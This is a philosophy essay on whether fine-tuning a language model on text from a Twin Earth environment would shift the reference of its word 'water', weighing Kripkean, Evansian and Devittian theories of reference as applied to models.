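# Slow switching in language models: when fine-tuning on another environment's text changes what a word refers to

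## The traveler, the model and the question

Slow switching is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A person moves, without noticing, from Earth to a planet that looks exactly like it but has a different liquid in its rivers and taps. The person keeps using the word "water", which at first still refers to the liquid on Earth. Many philosophers hold that after the person has lived long enough among the new people and the new liquid, the word refers to the new liquid. Tyler Burge introduced the case in 1988 while defending the idea that people know what they are thinking, and much of the later literature is about whether that defense works.

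Something similar could happen to a large language model when its developers train it on one body of text and later train it further on another. If the writers of the second used a familiar word for a different thing, the reference of the model's word (its relation to the thing or kind it stands for) may or may not have changed.

### Twin Earth

The second planet comes from two 1970s papers by Hilary Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes a version in which Twin Earth matches Earth down to its individual events, and everyone on Earth has a double there, but the planet has no H2O. In its place is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. Oscar, an ordinary English speaker who knows no chemistry, has a double called Twin Oscar. (Human bodies are mostly H2O, so the two could not really be exact doubles, but philosophers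 agree to ignore this.) When the two men say "water is scrumptious", Oscar is talking about H2O and Twin Oscar about XYZ.

Readers who don't find that verdict intuitive can consider what the speakers themselves could say, as Mandelkern and Linzen do in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). Once the chemistry is known, people on Earth can truly say that there is no water on Twin Earth, only a look-alike, and people on Twin Earth can truly say, in their own English, that there is no water on Earth, only H2O. Both groups can be right only if "water" refers to a different liquid when each group uses it.

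A conclusion about meaning requires one more premise. Gottlob Frege held that a term's meaning determines what it refers to, so two terms with the same meaning cannot refer to different things. Oscar's "water" and Twin Oscar's "water" refer to different things, so they differ in meaning. Since the two men are alike inside, the difference must come from something outside them. Putnam put it this way: "Meaning just ain't in the head" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*). Colin McGinn and Burge then extended the argument from words to thoughts, arguing that Oscar and his double think different things when each thinks what he would express with "water is wet".

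Content externalism is the general view that what a word or thought is about depends on its user's surroundings and history as well as the user's internal state. "Content" means what a word, sentence or thought represents, and by Frege's premise, a difference in reference implies a difference in content.

Many philosophers dispute the argument, including John Searle and Noam Chomsky. Others accept it but hold that words also have "narrow" content, which the environment does not affect. On one version, narrow content is a function from an environment to the liquid that "water" refers to there. Oscar and his double share this function and differ only in their environments. Anyone who rejects the verdict on Oscar altogether has no switch to explain, in people or in models. The rest of this report assumes the verdict is correct.

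### Oscar moves

Burge added travel to the thought experiment. In the usual retelling, secret government agents carry Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep. He wakes up, notices no difference and goes on living as before.

When the traveler arrives on Twin Earth, his word "water" still refers to H2O. He has had no dealings with XYZ, so if he points at a lake on the first morning and says "that's water", he is wrong. He then drinks XYZ, washes in it, and talks about it with neighbors who have never met anything else. Eventually his word refers to XYZ, and the same remark at the same lake is true. He can't notice the change by introspection, and lecture notes from Notre Dame quote Burge as saying that the person "would have no signs of the differences in his thoughts".

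Mulnix's *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching* explains that the traveler in Burge's own paper goes back and forth between the planets, and that a switch is slow when each stay lasts long enough for his thoughts to change. In a quick switch, he leaves before they change. The one-way trip is a simpler story and a better match for a model that goes through each stage of training once.

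The claim that the word's reference shifts rests on an intuition, and the PhilPapers summary says only that externalists "often say" the word comes to denote XYZ over time. Jane Heal, whose discussion appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, pointed out that the first days would be untidy. If asked on the third day what he means by "water", Oscar will offer what is in this glass, what he bathed in last week and what he skated on last winter. Some of that is XYZ and some of it is H2O. Heal suggests that speakers remember samples that set the standard for what else deserves the word, and that the switch has happened once samples from the new planet set that standard. Her suggestion explains how the reference changes but not how long the change takes. Mandik (2010), in *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, makes this omission an objection. He argues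 that externalists are committed to the switch being slow, and he presses them to account for its rate. The human case is supposed to guide the case of the model, but it doesn't settle how long a switch takes.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Given "she filled the kettle with", a good model puts most of the probability on "water". It computes these probabilities using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters.

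Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point, a procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the pretrained parameters, usually on much less text. The new adjustments add to the earlier ones and may or may not disturb what the model learned in pretraining.

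In practice, the second stage often has another purpose. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* describes the common kind, in which human feedback steers a model toward helpful, harmless and honest answers. The switching case needs only more next-token prediction on different text.

### The model case

Developers pretrain a text-only model on an Earth corpus, written by people who live with H2O, and then fine-tune it on a Twin Earth corpus, written by people who live with XYZ. Both corpora spell the word "water", so it enters the model as the same token. Neither corpus contains any statement that there are two liquids, which rules out both chemistry and any label from the developers that would distinguish them. To exclude chemistry, it is easiest to suppose that the writers on both planets live before anyone has analyzed the liquid, as in Mandelkern and Linzen's Twin Earth story.

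Miller argues in *‘Water’ and ‘Water’* that Putnam's thought experiment works only for someone who also accepts some highly controversial claims about what counts as the same word. One could say, for instance, that the two planets have different words that merely look alike, as "bank" for a river's edge and "bank" for a lender do, so it is no surprise that they refer to different things. For the model, the stipulated single spelling means only that it receives one token and cannot sort the occurrences by their form, whether "water" is philosophically one word or two.

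The stipulations also allow a comparison that wouldn't work with Oscar, because drinking the local liquid changes his body. Events on Twin Earth run parallel to events on Earth, so every document in the Twin Earth corpus has a letter-for-letter double written on Earth. Suppose the developers make two copies of the pretrained model and fine-tune one on the Twin Earth documents and the other on the Earth doubles, in the same order and with the same settings. The files are identical, so the copies finish with identical parameters and give the same response to any prompt under the same conditions. The copy trained only on Earth text has no connection with XYZ, and its "water" refers to H2O if it refers to anything. Testing the copies' behavior can't settle whether the other copy's "water" still refers to H2O, because every test gives the same result for both.

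Externalists have a reason to keep asking the question even if nothing anyone could measure in the model depends on the answer. They accept that Oscar and Twin Oscar refer to different liquids despite matching in every internal respect, and they expect the difference to lie in the history. A skeptic who drops the question because perhaps it has no answer would, by the same reasoning, have to doubt that Oscar and Twin Oscar refer to different liquids.

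Chalmers (2024) describes a similar case in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He imagines two physically identical beings, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, that think and use language but have no senses beyond textual input. The one on Earth refers to H2O with "water", and the other refers to XYZ. He adds that if language models can refer at all, there is no obvious reason why their reference could not depend on the environment in a similar way. But his beings are two separate systems, and neither moves to the other's planet. Koch argues that models can inherit reference from their training data, and he does not discuss a switch either. A short search found no published paper on a single model trained on one corpus and then the other, though one may exist. The model case above, with its stipulations and two copies, is therefore a new construction, as are the conclusions about models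 drawn from it.

### Chicory and endive

No one can collect a Twin Earth corpus, but the words "chicory" and "endive" come closer to a case that someone could test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits Peter Ludlow for the example, British and American English swap what the two words denote. British cooks call the tight pale heads chicory and the curly leaves endive, while American cooks do the reverse. A British and an American speaker who can't tell the greens apart might be alike in every relevant internal respect and still refer to different plants when they say that chicory is scrumptious.

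The clean swap simplifies real usage, though harmlessly here. In *Chicory and Endive*, an entry in the *Oxford Companion to Food*, Davidson (2014) warns of "much confusion" over the names, and his table gives "chicory" as both the English and the American name for the green form of one of the two plants.

Suppose developers pretrain a model on British text alone and then fine-tune it on American text. Before fine-tuning, "chicory" in its output is the British word and refers to the pale heads, if it refers at all. Afterwards, the same string may refer to the curly leaves. Unlike in the water case, fine-tuning will also change the descriptions the model associates with the word, because American recipes put "curly" and "frilly" next to "chicory" where British ones put them next to "endive". The word's statistics therefore change along with the environment the text comes from, and someone who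 thinks description alone fixes reference could explain a switch without externalism. Only text that names the greens without describing them would rule out that explanation.

Ordinary models rarely learn the words in this order, because internet text mixes both usages from the start. Still, the example makes the switch seem less exotic. Ludlow argued that people often switch between groups of speakers without noticing. His other example is "pragmatism", which refers to different theses in different philosophical circles. Jackman, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, reports that philosophers disagree about how common such switches are.

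### Where the model differs from Oscar

Oscar can see, drink and point to XYZ, and on Heal's account the samples he remembers change what his word "water" refers to. The model has no samples, so any connection it has to XYZ must run through the people who wrote the Twin Earth corpus, who did see and drink it. Chalmers thinks this is enough, since a linguistic community can supply the causal link between a user of a word and the thing it names. If he is right, the model lacks one of Oscar's two routes to XYZ, perception, but still has the other, the linguistic community.

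Oscar also lives among the new speakers. He orders water and gets XYZ, makes promises about it and argues over the bill. The model is trained on the Twin Earthians' sentences but doesn't interact with them during fine-tuning. It may well hold conversations later, but those could be with people on either planet. Anyone who ties the switch to taking part in a community's practice will have trouble finding a point in the training run when the model takes part.

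Oscar's old and new habits overlap for weeks or years, so his transition has no sharp boundary. The model's training does have one, because one update uses the last Earth document and the next uses the first Twin Earth document. The parameters just before and just after that boundary are almost exactly the same, so it doesn't show that reference changes sharply there. But we can measure the model's transition from it, so Mandik's puzzle about rate, which is about days or years for Oscar, is about the amount of text for the model.

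Finally, the model's developers have its training record, so they know the order in which it was trained on the documents. They can count the occurrences of "water" in each corpus, save the parameters from before the switch, and repeat the training with the corpora in the opposite order. In Oscar's case, only the agents who moved him know that he has traveled, and no one kept a copy of him from before the move.

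### When it shifts, and what the model can know

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is when, if ever, the model's "water" starts referring to XYZ, either instead of H2O or in addition to it. This can be a question about words alone. Koch assumes that current models have no mental states but argues that their words still refer, so the question arises even if the model has no thoughts.

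The other question is whether the model could know what its word then means. This requires more, because something in the model would have to count as knowing. Philosophers mainly dispute the corresponding question about Oscar, and one side argues that externalism leaves him unable to know his own thoughts by reflection. Establishing when a word shifted doesn't settle whether the model could know what it means. Developers with the record and a good theory of reference might work out that "water" had shifted two thirds of the way through fine-tuning, while the model could not tell. If the word never shifted, it would still be an open question whether the model could know that.

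## How a model's words could inherit reference from text

The model's "water" can switch from H2O to XYZ only if it referred to H2O in the first place. This is a large assumption, because the model has been trained on a lot of text about water but has had no contact with water itself. Many philosophers and linguists think that such a system produces strings that only look like language. The main reply starts from Saul Kripke's account of reference in *Naming and Necessity* (1980).

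### Fixing and transmission

Kripke argued that what a name refers to depends on how the name was introduced and passed on, not on which thing fits the description its users have in mind. Someone first fixes the reference, either by pointing at the thing or by stipulating that the name stands for whatever meets a certain description. Other people then pick up the name from those who already use it and pass it on. A speaker at the far end of this causal chain can refer to Richard Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist and would have trouble telling him from Murray Gell-Mann.

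Kripke says that a person who learns a name extends the chain only if they intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. He imagines hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding to give it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from people who were talking about the emperor, but his own use of it refers to the aardvark.

Words for natural kinds work in much the same way. In a story Kripke admits is artificial, someone points to some samples and declares that gold is the substance found in almost all of them. Later speakers inherit the word without seeing the samples or knowing any chemistry. The samples that fixed what "water" refers to were H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so Oscar and his double use the word to refer to different liquids.

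### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this account to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine a picnic where ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, just as a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Kurt Gödel proved this, but Luke has read a one-sentence article that credits Giuseppe Peano, and he knows nothing else about Peano. The ants have made no claim about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though the one thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel.

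Luke's beliefs can't explain this, so Mandelkern and Linzen look to the "natural history" of the word. Luke and a model trained on the same article both got the word from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. The strings in a corpus have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those histories. This is Mandelkern and Linzen's reply to skeptics, who often argue that models receive only strings of symbols, though they agree with the skeptics that a string's form doesn't determine what it stands for.

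Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine a person, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies, and he gradually learns to converse. They expect most people would accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes the name. But Izzy presumably has a person's intentions, so his case doesn't settle whether a model refers to Peano too. We ascribe to small children an implicit intention to follow their community's usage, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even that.

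Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that the natural history of a word does not in general ground its reference. To explain why "water" refers to H2O, we have to explain why it refers to H2O rather than to something else. The word's history on Earth rules out XYZ, which has no part in it, but not oxygen, because every encounter with H2O is also an encounter with oxygen. Ostertag tries to repair the account by adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water". He finds that this fails too, partly because chemists vary their own use of the word with the experiment they are doing.

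This is a good objection to the claim that history alone determines reference. It is less damaging to an account like Kripke's, on which the person who names the liquid can intend to name the whole substance and not an ingredient. If that intention rules out oxygen, it does so long before anyone trains a model, and the model only has to inherit the reference. Ostertag's more serious point for models is that Kripke's chain consists of intentions and not bare causes, so each new user, including the model, has to intend to preserve the reference.

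### Koch's argument

Koch accepts that models have no intentions and argues that they can do without them. His argument has three premises:

1. The names and kind words in the corpus refer, because the people who wrote them belong to chains that lead back to the things named.
2. Developers build a model to go on using words as the writers of its corpus use them. This secures the continuity that human learners secure with an intention.
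3. Once a user has acquired a word, the word keeps its reference unless the user forms an intention to use it differently.

It follows that these words refer to the same things in the model's output as in the corpus.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, deny that the words in a corpus refer. Few would agree, and their reasons apply to human writers as well. They also raise two narrower objections about how much the argument covers. First, causal chains suit words like "Peano" better than "democracy", which leads back to no object, or "here", which needs a speaker with a location. Second, models process tokens, which are sometimes only fragments of words. One widely used tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and it is hard to see what history of reference "lessness" could have. The switching case avoids both objections, since "water"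 is a standard example of a kind word and enters the model as a single token.

The premise about later uses is more open to dispute. Koch points out that people use names more or less automatically, without forming a new intention to match earlier speakers each time they mention Barack Obama. He discusses an objection from Kipper and Soysal that a view like his gives speakers control over a word only when they learn it. He answers that a speaker can change what a word refers to at any time by forming a conflicting intention, but doesn't need an intention to match earlier speakers to keep its reference the same.

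Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds Koch's condition too lax. Suppose someone keeps saying "Barack Obama" but, when asked, says she didn't intend to refer to anyone. We would start to doubt that she had been referring to Obama, yet she satisfies the condition. Green would require a matching intention at each use, though it can be implicit. His example may be persuasive partly because people normally do have the intention, so a denial suggests that the speaker was doing something else with the name, perhaps reciting it. It is less clear that the absence of an intention means the same in a system that never has any. If Koch's condition is right, a model without intentions meets it automatically, because it can't form a conflicting one.

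### Whether design can replace the intention

Most of the dispute is about the premise on design. Mallory, whom Koch quotes, objects that a chatbot does not use intentional repetition to secure whatever causal chain ties its output to its corpus. Koch responds that Kripke required an intention in order to exclude cases like the aardvark, where someone takes over a name and starts a new practice with it. People's intentions matter because they are free to do this, whereas a model is not, and its developers built it to continue the practices in its training data. Koch grants that this is a contingent fact about current models, since someone could train a system to deviate from human usage.

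Green objects to Koch's claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Models represent words as points in a space of numbers, based on how the words are distributed in text, and no one has established that people learn words like that. People can also do many things with words that models can't, such as describing a red beach ball in front of them. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was comparing what people and models do with words, whatever the mechanism. He adds that someone who can't see the ball, or can't apologize, may still refer with names. He seems right on both counts. Kripke's account was meant to explain how people refer to things they could never pick out themselves.

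The premise still has a gap, because continuing someone's use of a word could mean putting it in the same places or using it for the same thing. Koch needs the model to use the word for the same thing, but next-token prediction rewards it only for putting the word in the same places. A document from Twin Earth and its double from Earth have "water" in all the same places, so a model could match those places perfectly whichever liquid the word referred to. The source of the text therefore has to determine the liquid, and the model's design can ensure at most that the model won't deliberately depart from that source.

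Green thinks there is an easier way to show that a model's words refer. The philosopher J. L. Austin called it a "phatic act" to utter words as words of a certain language, following its grammar. Someone can do this without understanding the words. Green could utter the Swahili for "the dog barks" without knowing what it meant, and the first word would still refer to dogs. Models are sensitive to grammar, so on his view they perform phatic acts and their words have their usual reference. Koch answers that a phatic act also requires an intention to produce words of the language. A speaker whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said "go". And someone with perfect grammar who makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" doesn't refer to a person who, unknown to her, is really called that. Green's proposal would not help much with the switch in any case, because the grammar is the same on both planets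 and "usual reference" assumes we already know whether the model is using Earth's English or Twin Earth's.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Samuel Wheeler agrees that a model's words can refer but denies that any chain of communication reaches the model. He argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books, which doesn't depend on what Kant was asserting. On his account, reference comes from the designers' intentions. His bank sends messages addressed to "Samuel", which is also his son's name. Each message refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind, because people set up the system to work that way. Similarly, ChatGPT's words can refer because designers built it to give true and relevant answers. Human text still matters on this view, since an accidental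 duplicate of a model, not trained on anyone's posts, would not state truths.

Part of Wheeler's evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works. This adds little, because ChatGPT's replies in the same exchanges attributed the description to public documentation and not to introspection. The counting analogy is better, but a process that doesn't use meaning can still preserve reference. A photocopier works the same way whatever a letter is about, and the names on the copy still refer. Koch can't rely on the photocopier comparison either, because a model composes new sentences. If Wheeler is right, the switch depends on the developers' purpose as well as the text, so two companies could run identical training for customers on different planets and end up with models whose words refer to different liquids.

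### Two chains in one word

Koch does not apply his premises to the Twin Earth corpus, but they can be extended to it. The writers of that corpus belong to chains that lead back to XYZ, so their "water" refers to XYZ. Fine-tuning is the same operation as pretraining, and developers use it to make the model continue the uses in the new text. The model forms no conflicting intention. By the same reasoning that led to the conclusion that the model's "water" referred to H2O after pretraining, it refers to XYZ after fine-tuning.

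But the argument that the word refers to H2O still applies. Pretraining connected the word to H2O, and by Koch's premise about later uses, that connection lasts until the user forms an intention to break it, which this user can't do. The word therefore has two causal chains, one running back through the Earth corpus to H2O and the other through the Twin Earth corpus to XYZ, and the premises support both equally.

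People can often handle two chains of reference for the same name easily. Someone who knows two Samuels, for example, can intend one of them when she calls. Koch's argument replaces this intention with design. Developers built the model to continue the uses in its training text, and both corpora are training text, so the design doesn't select between them. Replacing intention with design therefore allows a system without intentions to inherit reference, but it also removes what would determine which chain the system inherits from.

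Ostertag's test gives the same result. He allowed that history could explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ on Earth, because XYZ has no part in the word's history there. After fine-tuning, both liquids are part of the history of the model's word, so history no longer distinguishes even these two.

Green makes the nearest published remark, about a model trained on text in which "Aristotle" sometimes names the philosopher and sometimes the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. He says that if both uses are common, the name is ambiguous in the model's output. In a sentence about the four causes it refers to the philosopher, and in one that mentions Jackie Onassis it refers to the magnate. Where the context doesn't help, there may be no fact about which man it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen say something similar about "kiwi", which can mean the bird or the fruit. In BERT, an earlier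 model, the internal representations of an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses, so an observer can often tell which sense is in use without appealing to anyone's intention.

Neither method works for "water". Every sentence in the Twin Earth corpus has a double on Earth, so no neighboring word favors one liquid. Even a sentence about the water in the Thames could come from either planet, because Twin Earth has its own Thames and "Thames" has picked up two chains as well. The contexts also don't differ in any way that could separate the model's representations of "water" into an H2O cluster and an XYZ cluster. "Chicory" is easier, because a recipe that calls the leaves curly is evidence of American usage.

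We could add a rule that favors the older chain, the newer one, or the one with more text behind it, but Koch's argument contains no such rule. He calls pretraining the "most essential" step for a model's language acquisition, but he is comparing it with the instruction training and human feedback that usually follow, not with a second round of next-token prediction, so the remark doesn't show that H2O has priority. He also says that pretraining secures continuity because it aims to make the model a perfect token predictor. Fine-tuning on the Twin Earth corpus has the same aim, so his reason gives the older chain no advantage.

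What Koch says about people provides a better case for the older chain. They need an intention to preserve reference when a name enters their mental lexicon, but after that they only have to avoid a conflicting intention. The model already has "water" when fine-tuning begins, so if a word can enter a lexicon only once, the Twin Earth corpus changes how the model uses the word without changing what it refers to.

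But this rule applies equally to Oscar. He also arrives with the word and never decides to use it differently, so his "water" would refer to H2O for the rest of his life. Anyone who accepts the usual verdict on Oscar has to reject the rule or explain why it holds only for models. Koch notes that some philosophers count unintended changes of reference as counterexamples to Kripke, and he sketches how rival theories by Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt, which allow for such changes, might apply to models. His Kripkean argument can establish that each chain reaches the model's word, but not which chain determines its reference.

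### If the model's words never referred

Some philosophers will take all this as a reason to deny that the model's words refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that only a speaker's intentions and other attitudes can settle which of several meanings a word has on an occasion. In their example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else assumes she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention counts for more than the context. They make the same point about varieties of English. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can mean part of a car in Britain, and an intention has to settle which conventions a speaker is following. They argue that models lack the necessary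 intentions, so their outputs have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can borrow a meaning. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat is stuck, her report means whatever the first speaker meant. But if she had overheard two people, each talking about a different kind, borrowing alone would not give her report one meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind this kind of case, where two chains lead to one word, and fine-tuning puts the model in a similar position.

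This doesn't show that the model's words never referred. Before fine-tuning, "water" had one chain and only one candidate referent, so it could still have referred then, even if it fails to pick out one of two liquids afterwards. Green's verdict of ambiguity fits the case just as well. To rule out reference before fine-tuning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their more general claim, which isn't specific to switching, that any string of marks has endlessly many possible interpretations and only attitudes can select one.

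A skeptic who accepts it should say that the model undergoes no switch, because its "water" refers to nothing before or after fine-tuning. The skeptic can consistently hold that Oscar does undergo a switch, since he has the attitudes that the model lacks. Baggio and Murphy follow P. F. Strawson in holding that people, not words, refer, and they think earlier critics have undermined externalism itself. Their view also puts in doubt the usual verdict on Oscar and the puzzle built on it.

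Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with denying that models' words refer. If "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, then a made-up claim in its biography of Peano isn't false until a reader interprets it. The same would go for anything the fine-tuned model wrote about water, which a reader on Earth would take to be about H2O and a reader on Twin Earth would take to be about XYZ. Skeptics about reference could still ask which liquid the model's training text was about, and a reader who wanted to learn about the liquid from her own tap would have a reason to care.

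Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have referential intentions, or if reference didn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds. Someone who shares his doubts can still suppose that the model's "water" once referred to H2O and ask what fine-tuning would do to that reference.

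## Theories on which reference can change without anyone intending it

On Koch's premises, the fine-tuned model's "water" has one causal chain running back to H2O and another to XYZ, and the premises give no rule for choosing between them. Several philosophers have proposed conditions under which a word's reference changes without anyone intending it, and one of these might supply the rule. Most of these philosophers had people in mind. Applying their conditions to the fine-tuned model is new, and they might not accept the results.

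### Madagascar

The name "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a secondhand report from Malay or Arab sailors and thought the name referred to the large island off the coast. He meant to use the name as the sailors did, and later readers and mapmakers meant to use it as he did. "Madagascar" now refers to the island, though nobody intended to change its reference. Gareth Evans used this case against Kripke in his 1973 paper "The Causal Theory of Names".

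This case is a problem for Kripke because every link in the chain satisfies his condition. People first used the name for a stretch of mainland, and each later speaker intended to keep the same reference, so on his account the name should still refer to the mainland. He can't explain the change the way he explains the aardvark named Napoleon, because the aardvark's owner knows he is starting a new practice and Marco Polo didn't.

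Kripke suggested in *Naming and Necessity* that people's present intention to refer to the island overrides their intention to match a distant use they know nothing about. That may be right about people, and it could be right about Oscar, who can point at a lake and mean the liquid in it. But it doesn't help with a model that has no present intention about either liquid. Wulfemeyer (2017), in *Reference-Shifting on a Causal-Historical Account*, agrees that Kripke's causal account can't handle such shifts. She keeps the causal chain but revises the account around it, and argues that her version is immune to Evans's counterexample.

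For decades philosophers relied on their own intuitions about these cases. *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Koch and Wiegmann, 2022) reports two experiments on whether other people share them. The experiments used variants of the Twin Earth story in which speakers constantly apply a word such as "water" or "salt" to a different kind of stuff. The results indicate that people judge that the word comes to refer to the new kind. Koch and Wiegmann take this as evidence against Kripke and as provisional evidence for the "causal source" view, their name for the approach that Evans and Michael Devitt share.

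The finding supports the usual verdict on Oscar more strongly than it supports any theory that explains that verdict. Kripke's remark about overriding intentions would also lead us to expect a switch in speakers who handle the new substance every day. The model never applies a word to anything in front of it, so judgments about people who do may not carry over to the model.

### Evans's dominant source

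Evans kept Kripke's idea that reference depends on causes but changed which causes matter. On his account, a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information its users associate with it. The information doesn't have to be true of that source, so a village's name for a man can still refer to him when most of the village's stories about him are false, as long as he is their dominant source.

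In *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on what the outputs of AI systems are about, Cappelen and Dever (2021) stress that dominance depends on how much each piece of information weighs, not on how many pieces there are. The balance can also change. They retell Evans's story of a boy nicknamed "Turnip" who leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers mistake him for the boy. At first, what they associate with "Turnip" comes mainly from the boy. As they see more of the stranger, he becomes the main source, and the name comes to refer to him.

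Evans also described a case closer to Oscar's. A woman gets to know a man slightly, and then his identical twin secretly takes his place. At first, most of her information still comes from the first man, so she is wrong when she thinks that he is in the room. Later, neither brother is the main source of her information, and she has confused the two. Eventually the twin becomes the main source, so she is right about who is in the room but wrong about when she first met him.

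Applied to liquids instead of brothers, Evans's condition gives the usual verdict on Oscar, with a period in the middle when his reference is confused. His "water" refers to XYZ once XYZ is the dominant source of what he associates with the word. It is hard to say when that happens, because most of what he associates with it is general, such as that water is wet, puts out fires and freezes in January. He learned these things from H2O, and his experience of XYZ only confirms them. H2O could stay dominant for decades if the source of a belief is whatever first caused it, but XYZ could take over within months if the source is whatever now sustains the belief. Evans's condition therefore allows for a slow switch but doesn't determine its rate, which is what Mandik asked about.

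### Word statistics as information

By "information" Evans meant a set of belief-like states, which Koch assumes models don't have. But Koch argues that the same information can take different forms. A notebook, a computer and a person's memory can all store the fact that Barack Obama is a former president. He borrows a method from Cappelen and Dever, who remove whatever is peculiar to people from theories of human content to find a pattern that other systems could share. Koch suggests that, for a model, the information associated with a name is roughly the stored data about which words tend to surround it.

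His final formula makes surprisingly little use of these statistics. Under it, a name used by the model refers to the dominant source of the information that *people whose texts are in the corpora* associate with the name. This works well for a model trained only on Earth text. After fine-tuning, though, the corpora come from two groups. The Earth writers' information about "water" comes from H2O, and the Twin Earth writers' information comes from XYZ. Which liquid dominates overall depends on how much each group counts, and the formula has no rule for weighting them.

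We could repair it by weighting each group according to how much it contributed to the model's stored statistics, but this has the strange result that "water" can keep referring to H2O however long the fine-tuning lasts. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to "water" after some stretch of text, and let *q* be how often "water" really comes next there in the new corpus. Under the usual training objective, the average push on the model's score for "water" is proportional to *q* − *p*. If the Twin Earth writers use the word exactly as the Earth writers did, and the model has already learned the Earth pattern, then *q* equals *p* and the pushes cancel out. Fine-tuning then leaves these statistics about where pretraining put them, so their source is still the Earth corpus.

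The repaired proposal predicts that the model's word will not switch if the two planets are perfectly alike. Oscar's word does switch, and the likeness only prevents him from noticing. The proposal predicts that "chicory" will switch, because American text changes which words surround it and so makes American writers a source of the statistics. It therefore predicts a switch when the descriptions around a word change, but not when only the environment changes. This is uncomfortably close to the view that descriptions determine reference, which Evans and Kripke both rejected.

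Koch could reply that the Twin Earth corpus will also contain reports of particular things that the Earth corpus didn't mention, such as a recent flood. What the model stores about the flood comes from XYZ, much as Oscar's new memories do. This is the strongest argument for a switch on the statistical reading, and it makes the date of the switch depend on how much news about water the second corpus contains.

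He could also point out that fine-tuning can damage what a model learned earlier. Where new occurrences of "water" prevent that damage, Twin Earth writers help to preserve the old statistics. Whether this makes them a source of those statistics is the same problem we met with Oscar's confirmed beliefs. Koch admits that his restatement is a rough sketch, but this missing detail matters, because statistics can replace beliefs in Evans's theory only if we can say what makes a statistic come from one liquid rather than the other.

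Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information given to it in training. Text counts whether or not it changed anything in the system, so there is no need to trace stored statistics. They deny that quantity determines which source is dominant. If it did, the much larger pretraining corpus would favor H2O.

Cappelen and Dever think dominance depends partly on what the people interpreting the system care about. Their guiding principle is to prefer the interpretation that gives those people the most knowledge. In one of their examples, developers feed a system economic data from the whole US, and it comes to rely mainly on the data from California. Its report that the outlook is good could be about either economy. Cappelen and Dever say the answer may depend on whether users want precise knowledge about one state or general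 knowledge about the country. They accept that reference can shift when interests change, even if the information in the system stays the same.

On this view, there might be no date during the training run when the reference of "water" changes. The finished model could refer to XYZ for readers on Twin Earth and to H2O for readers on Earth, and moving it from one planet to the other could change what its words refer to. Anyone who wants the model's case to resemble Oscar's will find this hard to accept, because what Oscar refers to doesn't depend on who is listening. Cappelen and Dever can answer that people have settled habits for interpreting each other but not yet for interpreting AI systems. They find it plausible that many questions about whether a system's reference has survived some change have no answer until speakers later decide them.

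### Devitt's multiple grounding

Devitt's theory also allows for unintended change, but it begins from people's encounters with a thing. The first naming ties a word to its referent, and so does each later use of the word by someone dealing directly with the thing. Devitt calls these occasions groundings. Once sailors had landed on the island and called it "Madagascar" often enough, the name referred to the island, despite Marco Polo's mishearing. As Koch states the condition, a name refers to the object that causally grounds the thoughts that dispose the speaker to use the name.

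Oscar grounds "water" in XYZ whenever he fills a glass and asks whether anyone else wants some water. His neighbors' groundings also reach him through conversation. His word has switched when the thoughts that lead him to say "water" are grounded in XYZ. This could happen sooner than on Evans's account. Oscar may have forty years of information from Earth, but if his childhood swims rarely come to mind, they do little to make him use the word.

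The model has never dealt with any liquid, so it can only inherit groundings from writers. Koch again suggests that data about the surrounding words can replace the thoughts that cause a speaker to use a name. With this substitution, his versions of Evans's and Devitt's theories give the same result for every model, although the original theories could give different results for Oscar. The substitution also removes the distinctive part of Devitt's condition, its focus on what leads to the use of the word.

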